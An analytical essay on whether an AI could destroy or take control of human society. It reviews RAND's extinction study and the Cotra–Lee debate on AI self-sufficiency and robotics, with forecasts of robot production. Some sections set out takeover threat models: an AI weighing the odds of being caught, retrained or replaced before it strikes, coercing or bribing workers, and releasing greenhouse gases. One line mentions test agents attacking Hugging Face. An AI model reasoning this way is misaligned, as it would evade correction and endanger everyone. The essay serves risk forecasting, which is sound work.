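An AI might try to practise making chips and running power grids before it destroyed human society. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI is doing these things than whether it is lying about its goals. This seems right for secret practice, since a modern fab costs billions of dollars and one for advanced chips would need ASML's machines. But the AI may not need to practise in secret. AI Impacts imagines people asking an AI to demonstrate that it could recreate itself, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. Even without such a request, AI systems would get this practice if chipmakers, mining companies and utilities each automated to save money, and each company would see only its own efficiency project.

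The AI might instead enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learnt what they know. AI Impacts answers that all the relevant people would have to cooperate, though they are spread around the world and may have very different politics. I'm inclined to think this overrates the difficulty, because most of these workers are already paid to do what the AI needs and would probably carry on if they didn't know who was ultimately giving the orders. But this route is an alternative to killing everyone, since the AI would be keeping people alive.

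Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI needs to survive to pursue long-term goals, and that an AI without such goals has less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. But some long-term goals can be achieved without the AI surviving. If developers built an AI to minimise the global warming that people cause in future, it could fully achieve that goal by killing everyone, and would lose nothing by shutting down afterwards. Somebody who wanted humanity dead could also give an AI that goal. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide happens among people and that the possibility deserves attention, but doesn't see it as the usual route to power.

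An AI could also be reckless because it failed to think ahead. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they got their own test runs stopped, which could not have helped them pass the test. They may have had no way to foresee this. But an AI's dependence on human society protects people only if the AI understands that dependence and acts on it, and no developer can currently guarantee that.

A reader's comment under the AI Impacts post agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but says the post gives little help in estimating how many more because it doesn't work through how the AI could solve the problem. This criticism is mostly fair. An AI planning an attack could stockpile chips, equip a few sites with solar panels and batteries, move robots to them and shut everything else down in an orderly way. Each step would help it last longer without people, but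 would also give people a chance to notice the preparations, especially if a data centre ordered several thousand robots with no obvious use for them.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND's 2025 study took a more systematic approach. Michael Vermeer, who led it and also wrote RAND's paper on countermeasures against a rogue AI, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

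They looked at three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team expected some people to survive. There are too many people in too many places, and too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably get close to 100%, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.
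- **Deliberate global heating.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable reports that the study accepted this as a true extinction threat, although its authors were unsure what AI would contribute.

The RAND team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need the objective, the physical means, and the ability to persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing and keep running without human maintainers. This last condition is close to the AI Impacts argument, but RAND reached it by asking what extinction would involve. The AI would have to track down the survivors after the people who ran the power grid had died. According to The Sociable, the study judged that the infrastructure AI currently depends on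 "would almost certainly shut down".

The argument that an AI's need to outlast people protects them is convincing for a pandemic but less so for global heating, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI got enough of them released while people were still running the power stations, the planet would keep warming even if the AI broke down the following year. The AI would first have to get past international monitoring, where the plan would be most likely to fail.

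The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about such risks, asks in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) why an AI much more intelligent than RAND's analysts should limit itself to the three methods they thought of. This is a reasonable criticism, though no study could fully answer it.

The Observatory also points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. The Dutch were already losing a ground war, so the example makes the Observatory's case look stronger than it is. But the Observatory is right that an AI could take control first and kill people later, or never. RAND's findings and the AI Impacts argument are therefore poor evidence about how likely a takeover is.

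### Starting again with two robots

AI safety researchers have argued online about how much equipment an AI would need to recover if it killed everyone. They used a deliberately small example. Everyone on Earth dies at once, and one AI, about as capable as a brilliant human scientist, is left running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Every time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also build more robots out of scavenged parts.

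People who think this AI would recover say that none of the equipment in the example has to fail soon. Solar panels can last 30 years. Chips might last for decades if the AI kept them clean and cool, and homes, warehouses and abandoned data centres would contain huge numbers of them. Robots are clumsy, but students have built remotely controlled ones for about $20,000 that can cook a meal. The AI would need a long time to get a chip industry running, but no people would be left to put it under time pressure.

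Sceptics reply that the grid would collapse within days and generators would break down within weeks or months, long before the AI had built anything. They add that robots and solar panels are products of long supply chains and would soon stop working without them. One sceptic expected an AI that hadn't automated the economy first to need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild, because it would have very little compute and people have already used up the most accessible resources. But a solar panel that isn't connected to the grid would still work after the grid failed. Once the other side made this clear, the sceptic agreed that the AI in the example could rebuild, slowly and painfully.

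How hard it would be to power the AI depends a lot on the assumption that it fits on one chip. A 400-watt household panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so one H100 would need about ten panels and a battery. A trillion-parameter model running on thirteen H100s would need 130 panels and about 130 kilowatt-hours of storage for a 14-hour night, roughly the capacity of two electric cars. Cooling and the rest of the server would add to this. A large solar farm has many thousands of panels, so it could supply enough electricity. Wiring everything together with two robots would be harder, especially as many home solar systems shut off when the grid fails.

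The robots would also have to replace themselves. Let *L* be the number of years a robot works before it breaks beyond repair, and *b* the number of years of robot labour needed to build a new one. If all the robots spend their time building robots, their number changes at a yearly rate of 1/*b* − 1/*L*. They multiply if *L* is greater than *b*, and die out if *L* is smaller.

| A robot lasts | Labour to build one | Yearly growth rate | Time from 2 robots to a million |
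|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 0.80 | 16 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.17 | 79 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | −0.17 | Never |

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree on the set-up can still disagree completely about the result. Today's robots probably belong in the bottom row, since nobody has shown one that can build another from scrap without help. Two robots would also be very vulnerable to bad luck, because a single accident could disable both.

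### Making chips the slow way

The AI could run on scavenged chips for a while by keeping spares switched off and improving its software so that it needed fewer chips. If it doubled its software's efficiency every seven years, it could offset losing 9% of its chips a year. But software research usually needs a lot of compute, and an AI running on scavenged chips wouldn't have much, so it would eventually have to make new ones.

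The AI might not have to copy today's chip supply chain. Companies compete on cost, so they use complicated machines that produce chips quickly. An AI with no competitors could choose simple machines and accept low output. One candidate is electron-beam lithography. ASML's machines use light to print a whole area of the pattern at once, while an electron-beam machine draws it bit by bit. Electron-beam machines can draw finer details and are much easier to build, but they are far too slow to mass-produce chips.

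The time needed to draw one layer is the area to be drawn, multiplied by the electric charge that the wafer's coating needs per unit of area, and divided by the beam's current. If the coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam carries one nanoampere, and the pattern covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer (about 350 square centimetres), one layer takes 35 million seconds, which is more than a year. Twenty finely patterned layers take 22 years. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so making the 9,000 chips a year that a fleet of 100,000 needs would take more than 3,000 machines working nonstop and producing no defective chips.

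That would be an enormous but not impossible workshop, and the AI could shrink it by accepting coarser patterns or using stronger beams. Besides lithography, the AI would have to purify silicon, deposit and etch the layers, make memory chips, and supply all these processes with chemicals and spare parts. Even 10,000 robots would be fewer than one for every thousand people who, by Cotra's guess, keep today's AI running, so they would have to rely on a much smaller and cruder industry.

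### Who would recover first?

The two-robot example assumes that everyone is dead. RAND's work suggests that a real attack might well leave survivors, who would also have to recover.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| To get through the first month | Water, food and shelter | Power that doesn't need the grid, and chips already connected to it |
| To last ten years | Farming | Spare chips and batteries, and robots that can repair the site and one another |
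| To grow in number | Children, who take about twenty years to grow up | More chips, and robots that last longer than they take to build |
| To rebuild industry | Books, salvage and enough people to specialise | Mines, chip factories and many skills it has never practised |
| What could finish them off | Another pandemic, a war or failed harvests | A fire or storm, a missing part, or survivors with hammers |

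People are more likely to survive than AI, because AI can't run without chips and people lived without them until the twentieth century. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but that may be too hopeful. According to The Sociable, RAND warned in its study that a much-reduced population would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe, and might die out even if it had been large enough to recover.

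People would also recover slowly. If 800,000 survived and the population grew by 2% a year, which is fast by historical standards, it would take almost 130 years to reach ten million and about 465 to get back to eight billion. An AI with robots like those in the top row of the earlier table could have a million of them in 16 years. People are more likely to survive, but an AI that could keep its robots multiplying might rebuild first.

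The AI would still have to get through the early years with human survivors nearby. A solar farm is hard to hide, and anyone who reached it could cut the cables. Hundreds of thousands of people would probably defeat a few dozen robots, provided they knew where the site was and could spare time from finding food. They might also choose to keep the AI running if it gave them useful help, such as good medical advice. A collapse that left many survivors, as a nuclear war might, could be worse for the AI than either peace or human extinction, because it would lose its workforce and still have enemies.

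### What waiting would cost the AI

An AI with long-term goals therefore has good reason not to kill people until it can manage without them. But AI Impacts doesn't consider that while the AI waits, its developers could catch it, retrain it or replace it with another model.

Suppose there is a probability *h* each year that this happens, and that AI needs *T* more years to become what Cotra calls self-sufficient. The AI then gets through the wait with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. Let *q* be the probability that it could rebuild if it killed everyone now. If those were its only two options, and it could be sure of success once it was self-sufficient, waiting would be better when

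(1 − *h*)^*T* > *q*.

With a ten-year wait and a 5% risk each year, the AI has a 60% chance of surviving the wait, so it should wait unless its chance of rebuilding is even higher. If the risk is 30% a year, its chance of surviving the wait falls to 3%, and destroying society could make sense even with a low chance of rebuilding. The 30% figure may be closer to the truth for any single model, because the leading companies often replace their best model within a year. A model that expected its successors to pursue the same goals would lose less by being replaced.

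Better monitoring could prompt a hostile AI to act sooner, because an AI that expects people to catch it has less reason to wait. Monitoring is still worth having, because people can stop an AI that they catch, and in 2026 the chance that an AI could rebuild after killing everyone is probably close to zero. More capable robots would raise that chance and shorten the time an AI had to wait before it could survive without people. An AI would have less reason to keep people alive as machines learned to do the work that people now do for it.

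## When could AI keep its own industry running without people?

In January 2026, Cotra proposed that forecasters try to predict when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep copying itself even if every human died. A remote data centre with solar panels and a warehouse of spare chips might run for years after everyone died, but it wouldn't count as self-sufficient, because it couldn't make more chips when the spares ran out. Cotra expects AI systems could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need new chips and power stations. They would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She thinks today's AI systems clearly can't do all this.

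AI systems could also fail the test despite having every skill they needed. Suppose they could run a power grid using robots, but utilities still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the AI systems would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed, which would probably happen within days. So self-sufficiency depends on how widely people have deployed AI and robots, as well as what AI can do.

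Cotra doubts that the AI industry would take more than a couple of years to automate its work once AI could do it. The industry likes new technology and faces little regulation, and an AI company could take over the work of a supplier that automated too slowly. This seems right for chip designers but less so for the mines and electricity grids that AI also needs, partly because an AI company can't easily take over a national grid.

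### Six milestones

*Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes three thresholds an industry could cross as machines take over its work. The thresholds depend on how much output the industry would lose without its people and how much without its machines.

| Threshold | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something, however little | Farming hasn't got there: without people, tractors would sit in the fields and output would fall to zero |
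| Parity | Losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people | An imaginary factory that would lose 70% of its output without AI and 40% without people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | Chess, where a human partner adds cost and no strength to a computer |

The losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, yet farming is still short of adequacy.

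She applies the thresholds to both AI research and AI production (the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants), which makes six milestones. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be very surprised if it had already happened. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. If each step takes that long, AI research would reach supremacy around 2031.

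Cotra expects the AI systems produced by this process to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to control. Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, which she thinks might arrive within five years and more likely than not will by early 2036.

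People may not notice when AI first becomes able to keep its own industry running without them, because nobody would hand over an industry to machines that could barely run it. Cotra also expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace them.

### Ten years or fifty?

Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's timeline is much too short. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agree on what self-sufficiency means, but Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

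Lee bases this on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose four-mile-an-hour robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but that still hasn't happened, even though Lee can't identify any missing technical breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins slowed it down. Waymo's self-driving cars followed a similar path. Their software handled 99% of situations a decade ago, but people found it very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

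These examples are good reasons to be cautious about schedules, but people did all the engineering in both. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and do a growing share of the engineering. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so he and Cotra mostly disagree about what happens after that.

### Hands and elbows

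Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the sensors needed to record what a skilled hand feels don't really exist yet, which would make it hard to train robots on those sensations. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

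Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives some good evidence for this. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. In both cases people did skilled work with crude hands, so a sufficiently capable AI might be able to as well.

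It might be slow, however. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. An AI population with no human competitors could tolerate slow robots, but factory owners choosing between robots and employees might not, and the robots won't be in factories unless somebody buys them first. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Robots' poor hands are therefore probably not the main obstacle.

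Durability looks like a harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heal from minor injuries. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out, and says nobody could make money from it. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours, if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. At that rate, Lee's robot would save only about $5,000 before its first trip back to the factory.

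There is little public evidence on how long humanoid robots last in real jobs. International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports that an 11-month trial of Figure AI's robots at a BMW plant totalled 1,250 robot hours, less than one full-time employee would have worked in that time. It also gives a battery life of about four hours for two other companies' robots. The article is an enthusiastic ranking of manufacturers, so its numbers need checking, and it doesn't state how often the robots needed repair.

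### Who would pay to automate a chip factory?

Lee's other main objection concerns the unwritten knowledge of chip-factory workers. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this work because it would be profitable, but Lee wasn't sure it would be. Automation would save the salaries of a few thousand workers, but he asked whether the factory would produce chips any faster without them.

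Cotra replied that the money is in building more factories to meet the demand for AI chips. Collier added that the United States, which wants to make more of its own chips, doesn't have enough trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that a shortage of expert knowledge was limiting their number.

If Lee is right, companies would have a stronger reason to automate the experts' work, because the need for experts would be the main thing stopping them from building more factories. But their work might also be the hardest part to automate. A company can record what a technician does on an ordinary night, but a fault that appears once in five years leaves very little training data.

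Profit is a weaker incentive further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that the AI industry depends on thousands of components, and that nobody may have much reason to train an AI to make each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make most of them. She draws a comparison with language models, which learnt coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from one broad set of training data. If robots learn physical skills this way, nobody will need a separate business case for automating each obscure factory. Otherwise, Lee's timeline looks much more plausible.

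### Could AI do without robots?

Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might instead become self-sufficient by directing people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to argue that this is very unlikely.

A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives a more specific version. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and metamorphosis rearranges living tissue into a new form. The reader suggests growing huge numbers of small fly-like creatures and merging them into large biological robots, which could then build ordinary mines and factories. At the fruit fly's rate, one gram would become a million tonnes in 40 doublings, or 40 to 120 days. The creatures would run out of food long before then, and nobody knows how to merge such creatures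 into a robot.

Lee doesn't rule out something like this, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but are nowhere close to building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. This disagreement is about how quickly a superintelligent AI could invent things, and robot sales provide almost no evidence about that. Anyone who takes this route seriously has less reason than Lee to be reassured by slow progress in robotics.

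### When only some human hands are left

AI could stop needing people's knowledge well before it stopped needing their physical labor. Cotra describes an AI population that relies on unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if people were willing to do this work, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

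Cotra and Lee disagree widely on how many workers AI would need to keep its industry running. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee's first guess was tens of millions of people, which is roughly how many they both think sustain AI today. He later said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

The gap between Cotra and Lee is so large partly because they imagine different robots. Cotra's can do nearly everything on site, while Lee's leave a little work for people at every mine, crawl space and telephone pole. Even a little work at each site can require many people, because keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees. At that rate, 1,000 people could cover only 200 sites. If the AI industry had 100,000 sites that each needed someone present, it would employ half a million people,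 even if they spent most of their shifts waiting for something to break.

Travelling repair crews could greatly reduce the number of people needed if the AI could accept long breakdowns. Cotra's few thousand people might therefore be enough for a small AI population that grew slowly, but a large one trying to grow quickly would probably need many more. The number matters because an AI could bribe or coerce a few thousand people much more easily than tens of millions.

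### How quickly could people build the robots?

Lee thinks that even after somebody builds a robot with most of a human body's abilities, producing 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones would take another 10 to 20 years. Whether that is reasonable depends mainly on how quickly production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes 13.3 doublings, which is about 13 years if output doubles every year and under seven if it doubles every six months.

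Humanoid robot production has recently grown at close to the faster rate. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary a lot:

- Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).
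- Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 worldwide, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
- A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, which ChinaTechNews also reports.
- The head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone, according to Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

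Counts of humanoid robots may differ in what they include. Agibot, the largest manufacturer, counts robots on wheels, but its rival Unitree says these shouldn't be included. This makes little difference to the forecast, because starting with twice as many robots would bring forward the date when there are 100 million by only one doubling time, or about six to 16 months at the growth rates in the table below.

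The growth rate matters much more. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 shipments in the same half of 2025, so shipments doubled 1.9 times in a year. The firm expects much slower growth from 2026 to 2030, from about 60,000 robots to 500,000. The table starts from the firm's 2026 forecast.

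| Growth from 2026 | Doublings a year | Output reaches 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's forecast to 2030, continued | 0.8 | About 2040 |
| Output doubles yearly | 1 | About 2037 |
| The past year's growth, continued | 1.9 | About 2032 |

Forecasters have recently underestimated the market for humanoid robots. Chloe Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 robots to 50,000. However, Denain and Rivière warn that the current growth rate is probably anomalous, because growth started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

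The sales figures support this warning. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), a Spanish news article, gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use. Entertainment accounted for 33.6%, data production and research for 27%, and guiding visitors for 19%. Only 12.8% went to industrial manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots in half a year. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but that presumably includes some showroom and reception robots that Counterpoint counts under other uses. An ninh Thủ đô also reports that relatively few robots are doing economically valuable work.

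A shortage of parts could also slow robot production. A humanoid's joints need reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and Denain and Rivière's standard humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand because reducers don't need the extreme precision of chips, but very dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs.

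Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough for demand to jump enormously at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and often over two years elsewhere. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year between 2034 and 2037, somewhat sooner than Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years suggests.

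Cotra's date doesn't require that many robots, because she thinks millions could sustain a reasonably large AI population. If she is right, demand could jump as late as about 2031 and still leave time to build them by 2036. Manufacturing doesn't rule out her forecast, but robots would have to progress from trade-fair demonstrations to competent work within about five years.

The robots would also have to last, because the number working settles at annual output multiplied by average lifetime. If factories make 100 million a year, 500 million are working at any time if each lasts five years, but fewer than two million if each lasts a week. Failures like Lee's worn-out elbow could therefore cancel out most of the benefit of several years' growth in production.

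### How fast could automated industry grow?

Binder asks what would happen once AI could do all the work that people do. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and figures for each industry's buildings and equipment. He finds that physical production could double about once a year if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested all the output. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years.

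A version with one product shows why. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines makes *y* dollars' worth of new machines a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the owners reinvest a share *s* of this. The stock of machines doubles in about 0.69/(*s* × *y*) years. If *y* is 0.7, that is about one year if the owners reinvest everything and two if they reinvest half (Binder's full model gives 20 months). Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

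The result doesn't depend on new inventions. Binder finds that it would hardly change if robots and chips were ten times more expensive. Mining is only about 1% of output, so scarcer ores wouldn't slow growth much either. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time, and that electricity generation would take about four. In Binder's estimate, robot production would rise to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière think likely for humanoids. But Binder also counts robotic arms and self-driving excavators, and Denain and Rivière don't account for how robots could help build more robots.

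Input-output tables can't settle Lee's objection, because a repair that only one technician understands barely shows up in an industry's accounts. Binder replies that growth wouldn't stop just because machines couldn't do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to that task from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour.

This is a good argument that growth could be fast, but an industry 20 times larger than today's would still stop if the people doing one task in twenty died. AI-run industry could therefore grow explosively for years without being self-sufficient. Binder doesn't claim to know when AI will be able to do all human work, and mentions 2030 and 2050 as possibilities. His calculation suggests that the robots could be built faster than Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years, but it doesn't establish when construction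 would begin.

### Evidence to look for by 2029

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch. The thresholds below are rough suggestions based on the numbers above.

| Evidence | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids built in 2029 | Over a million, mostly for productive work | Under 300,000, or mostly for shows and research |
| Durability | Months of full-time work between repairs | Days or weeks |
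| Hands | Steady improvement each year | Little improvement despite heavy spending |
| General skill | One robot handles new tasks in unfamiliar places | Each new task needs its own training and engineering |
| Chip factories | Robots fix faults they haven't seen before | Technicians still fix them |

Politics could make the first row misleading. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and related parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô. American sales could therefore be low even if the robots were good. Binder expects bans to move production elsewhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

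If specialised machines spread quickly while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would count this as progress, since machines would be doing more of the work. But Lee would see it as a sign that people will remain essential, because he expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with a simple machine and hire someone to do the rest.

A more direct test would be to lock everyone out of a chip factory, a mine or a power station for a month and see whether it kept running through its normal breakdowns. Its owner would have little reason to try this, because a few technicians cost almost nothing compared with a ruined month of production. A government that wanted to know how much AI still depended on people would probably have to pay for the test.

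## Could an AI take power while it still needed human workers?

An AI system that needs people to run its power stations may not have to obey them. Kings and dictators needed people to grow their food and fight their wars, and most of their subjects obeyed anyway. A peasant who refused to work risked a beating or worse, while the king lost almost nothing. The peasants could have starved him by all refusing at once, but none of them wanted to be the first to refuse.

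In an online debate about how fast AI could take over, one participant asked why Stalin came to control the Soviet Union when other people could have jailed him. The other replied that Stalin had waited for years, used his position as general secretary of the Communist Party, and made and broke alliances. He also took over a country that already had farms, factories and an army. The example suggests that an AI could take control of an economy while humans still did the work, but that it would need time and human allies. Without capable robots, it would also need human police to arrest anyone who disobeyed.

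Cotra's forecasts are about AI that could survive without humans, but she thinks a takeover could happen before then. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. An AI that tried to take over early would have to work towards self-sufficiency, so she suggests watching for signs of this. She also thinks developers should introduce safeguards before AI becomes self-sufficient.

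The Existential Risk Observatory, in its reply to RAND, also expected that an AI would take control first and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the reply added that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and that past genocides needed very little technology.

The Observatory's argument assumes that an AI that took control would keep it. But a ruler who depends on workers can lose control again, and the conquerors in the Observatory's Dutch example had an army that could occupy the country afterwards.

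### Four ways to get people to work

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might obtain human labour.

| Method | Why someone might go along with it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The job looks ordinary, or the person doesn't mind breaking the law | Banks or police cut off the money |
| Promises | The AI offers wealth, power or better health once it is in charge | People doubt that it will keep its word |
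| Persuasion | They believe a false story, or sincerely want the AI to win | Other people argue back, or the story falls apart |
| Coercion | The AI threatens to hurt them or to reveal a secret | They go to the police, or the people meant to carry out the threat refuse |

Payment is probably the most important way for an AI to get human labor, because most of the workers it needs already have employers who pay them. Carlsmith points out that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, for example by selling useful goods and services. The people working for it would then have no obvious reason to stop.

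The fewer workers an AI needs, the more it could rely on bribes. Paying 30 million people $30,000 a year would cost $900 billion a year, which is too much to steal quietly, so the AI would need a large legitimate business or control of other people's businesses. Paying 5,000 people $1 million each would cost only $5 billion. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that a few coerced people or willing defectors would matter a great deal once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of workers.

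Threats and secret promises are hard to use on a large scale, because anyone who receives one could tell the authorities. If each person has a 1% chance of telling in a given year, the chance that the secret lasts the year is 90% with ten people, 37% with a hundred, and almost zero with a thousand.

People disagree about how well persuasion would work. The Observatory thinks an AI might manipulate traditional and social media so effectively that nobody resists. A reader of Understanding AI doubted that an AI's need for people to do physical work is a safe barrier, and cited Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory that led a man to fire a rifle in a Washington restaurant in 2016. Another reader replied that such movements are made up mostly of true believers and depend on a sense of belonging, so software might struggle to start one. An AI could join an existing movement instead. But persuading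 someone to maintain an electrical transformer for ten years is much harder than persuading them to do one reckless thing.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He supposes that AI systems with human-like skills want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. He thinks they would have a good chance because there could be so many of them.

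Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky starts from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that training a human-level system around 2036 takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training would therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The same amount could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

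That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies on each chip. There might quickly be billions of them.

By the same figures, such a population would depend heavily on human industry. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, enough to run four copies. So 300 million copies would need 75 million H100s, which would draw over 50 gigawatts before cooling. If the chips failed at the 9% yearly rate seen in Llama 3's training, somebody would have to make nearly seven million replacements a year. Better chips would reduce these numbers, but the copies would still need power stations and chip factories.

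One of several objections to Karnofsky's argument came from a reader who checked the calculation using today's language models and found a smaller gap between the computation needed to train a model and to run it. As a rough rule, running a model with as much computation as it took to train it produces about as much text as it was trained on. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A copy producing ten tokens a second would produce about 315 million a year, so the computation used for training could run about 48,000 copies for a year. The reader thought the rule could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but even half a million copies is far fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million.

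This objection casts more doubt on Karnofsky's number than on his conclusion. AI companies own many more chips than they use for one training run, and a company with a human-level system could raise money to buy more. The reader mostly came to agree with Karnofsky, but expected the gap to stop growing once developers ran out of new training data.

Another critic asked what anyone would do with hundreds of millions of AI copies doing office work. Somebody would have to organise them, and any product they designed would still need prototypes, testing and often regulatory approval. This is a good reason to expect a delay between creating the copies and gaining much physical power from them. The critic still considered a takeover plausible with far fewer copies, and also thought that rival governments might build fortified AI research sites with their own power supplies. A hostile AI inside one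 would be harder for outsiders to switch off.

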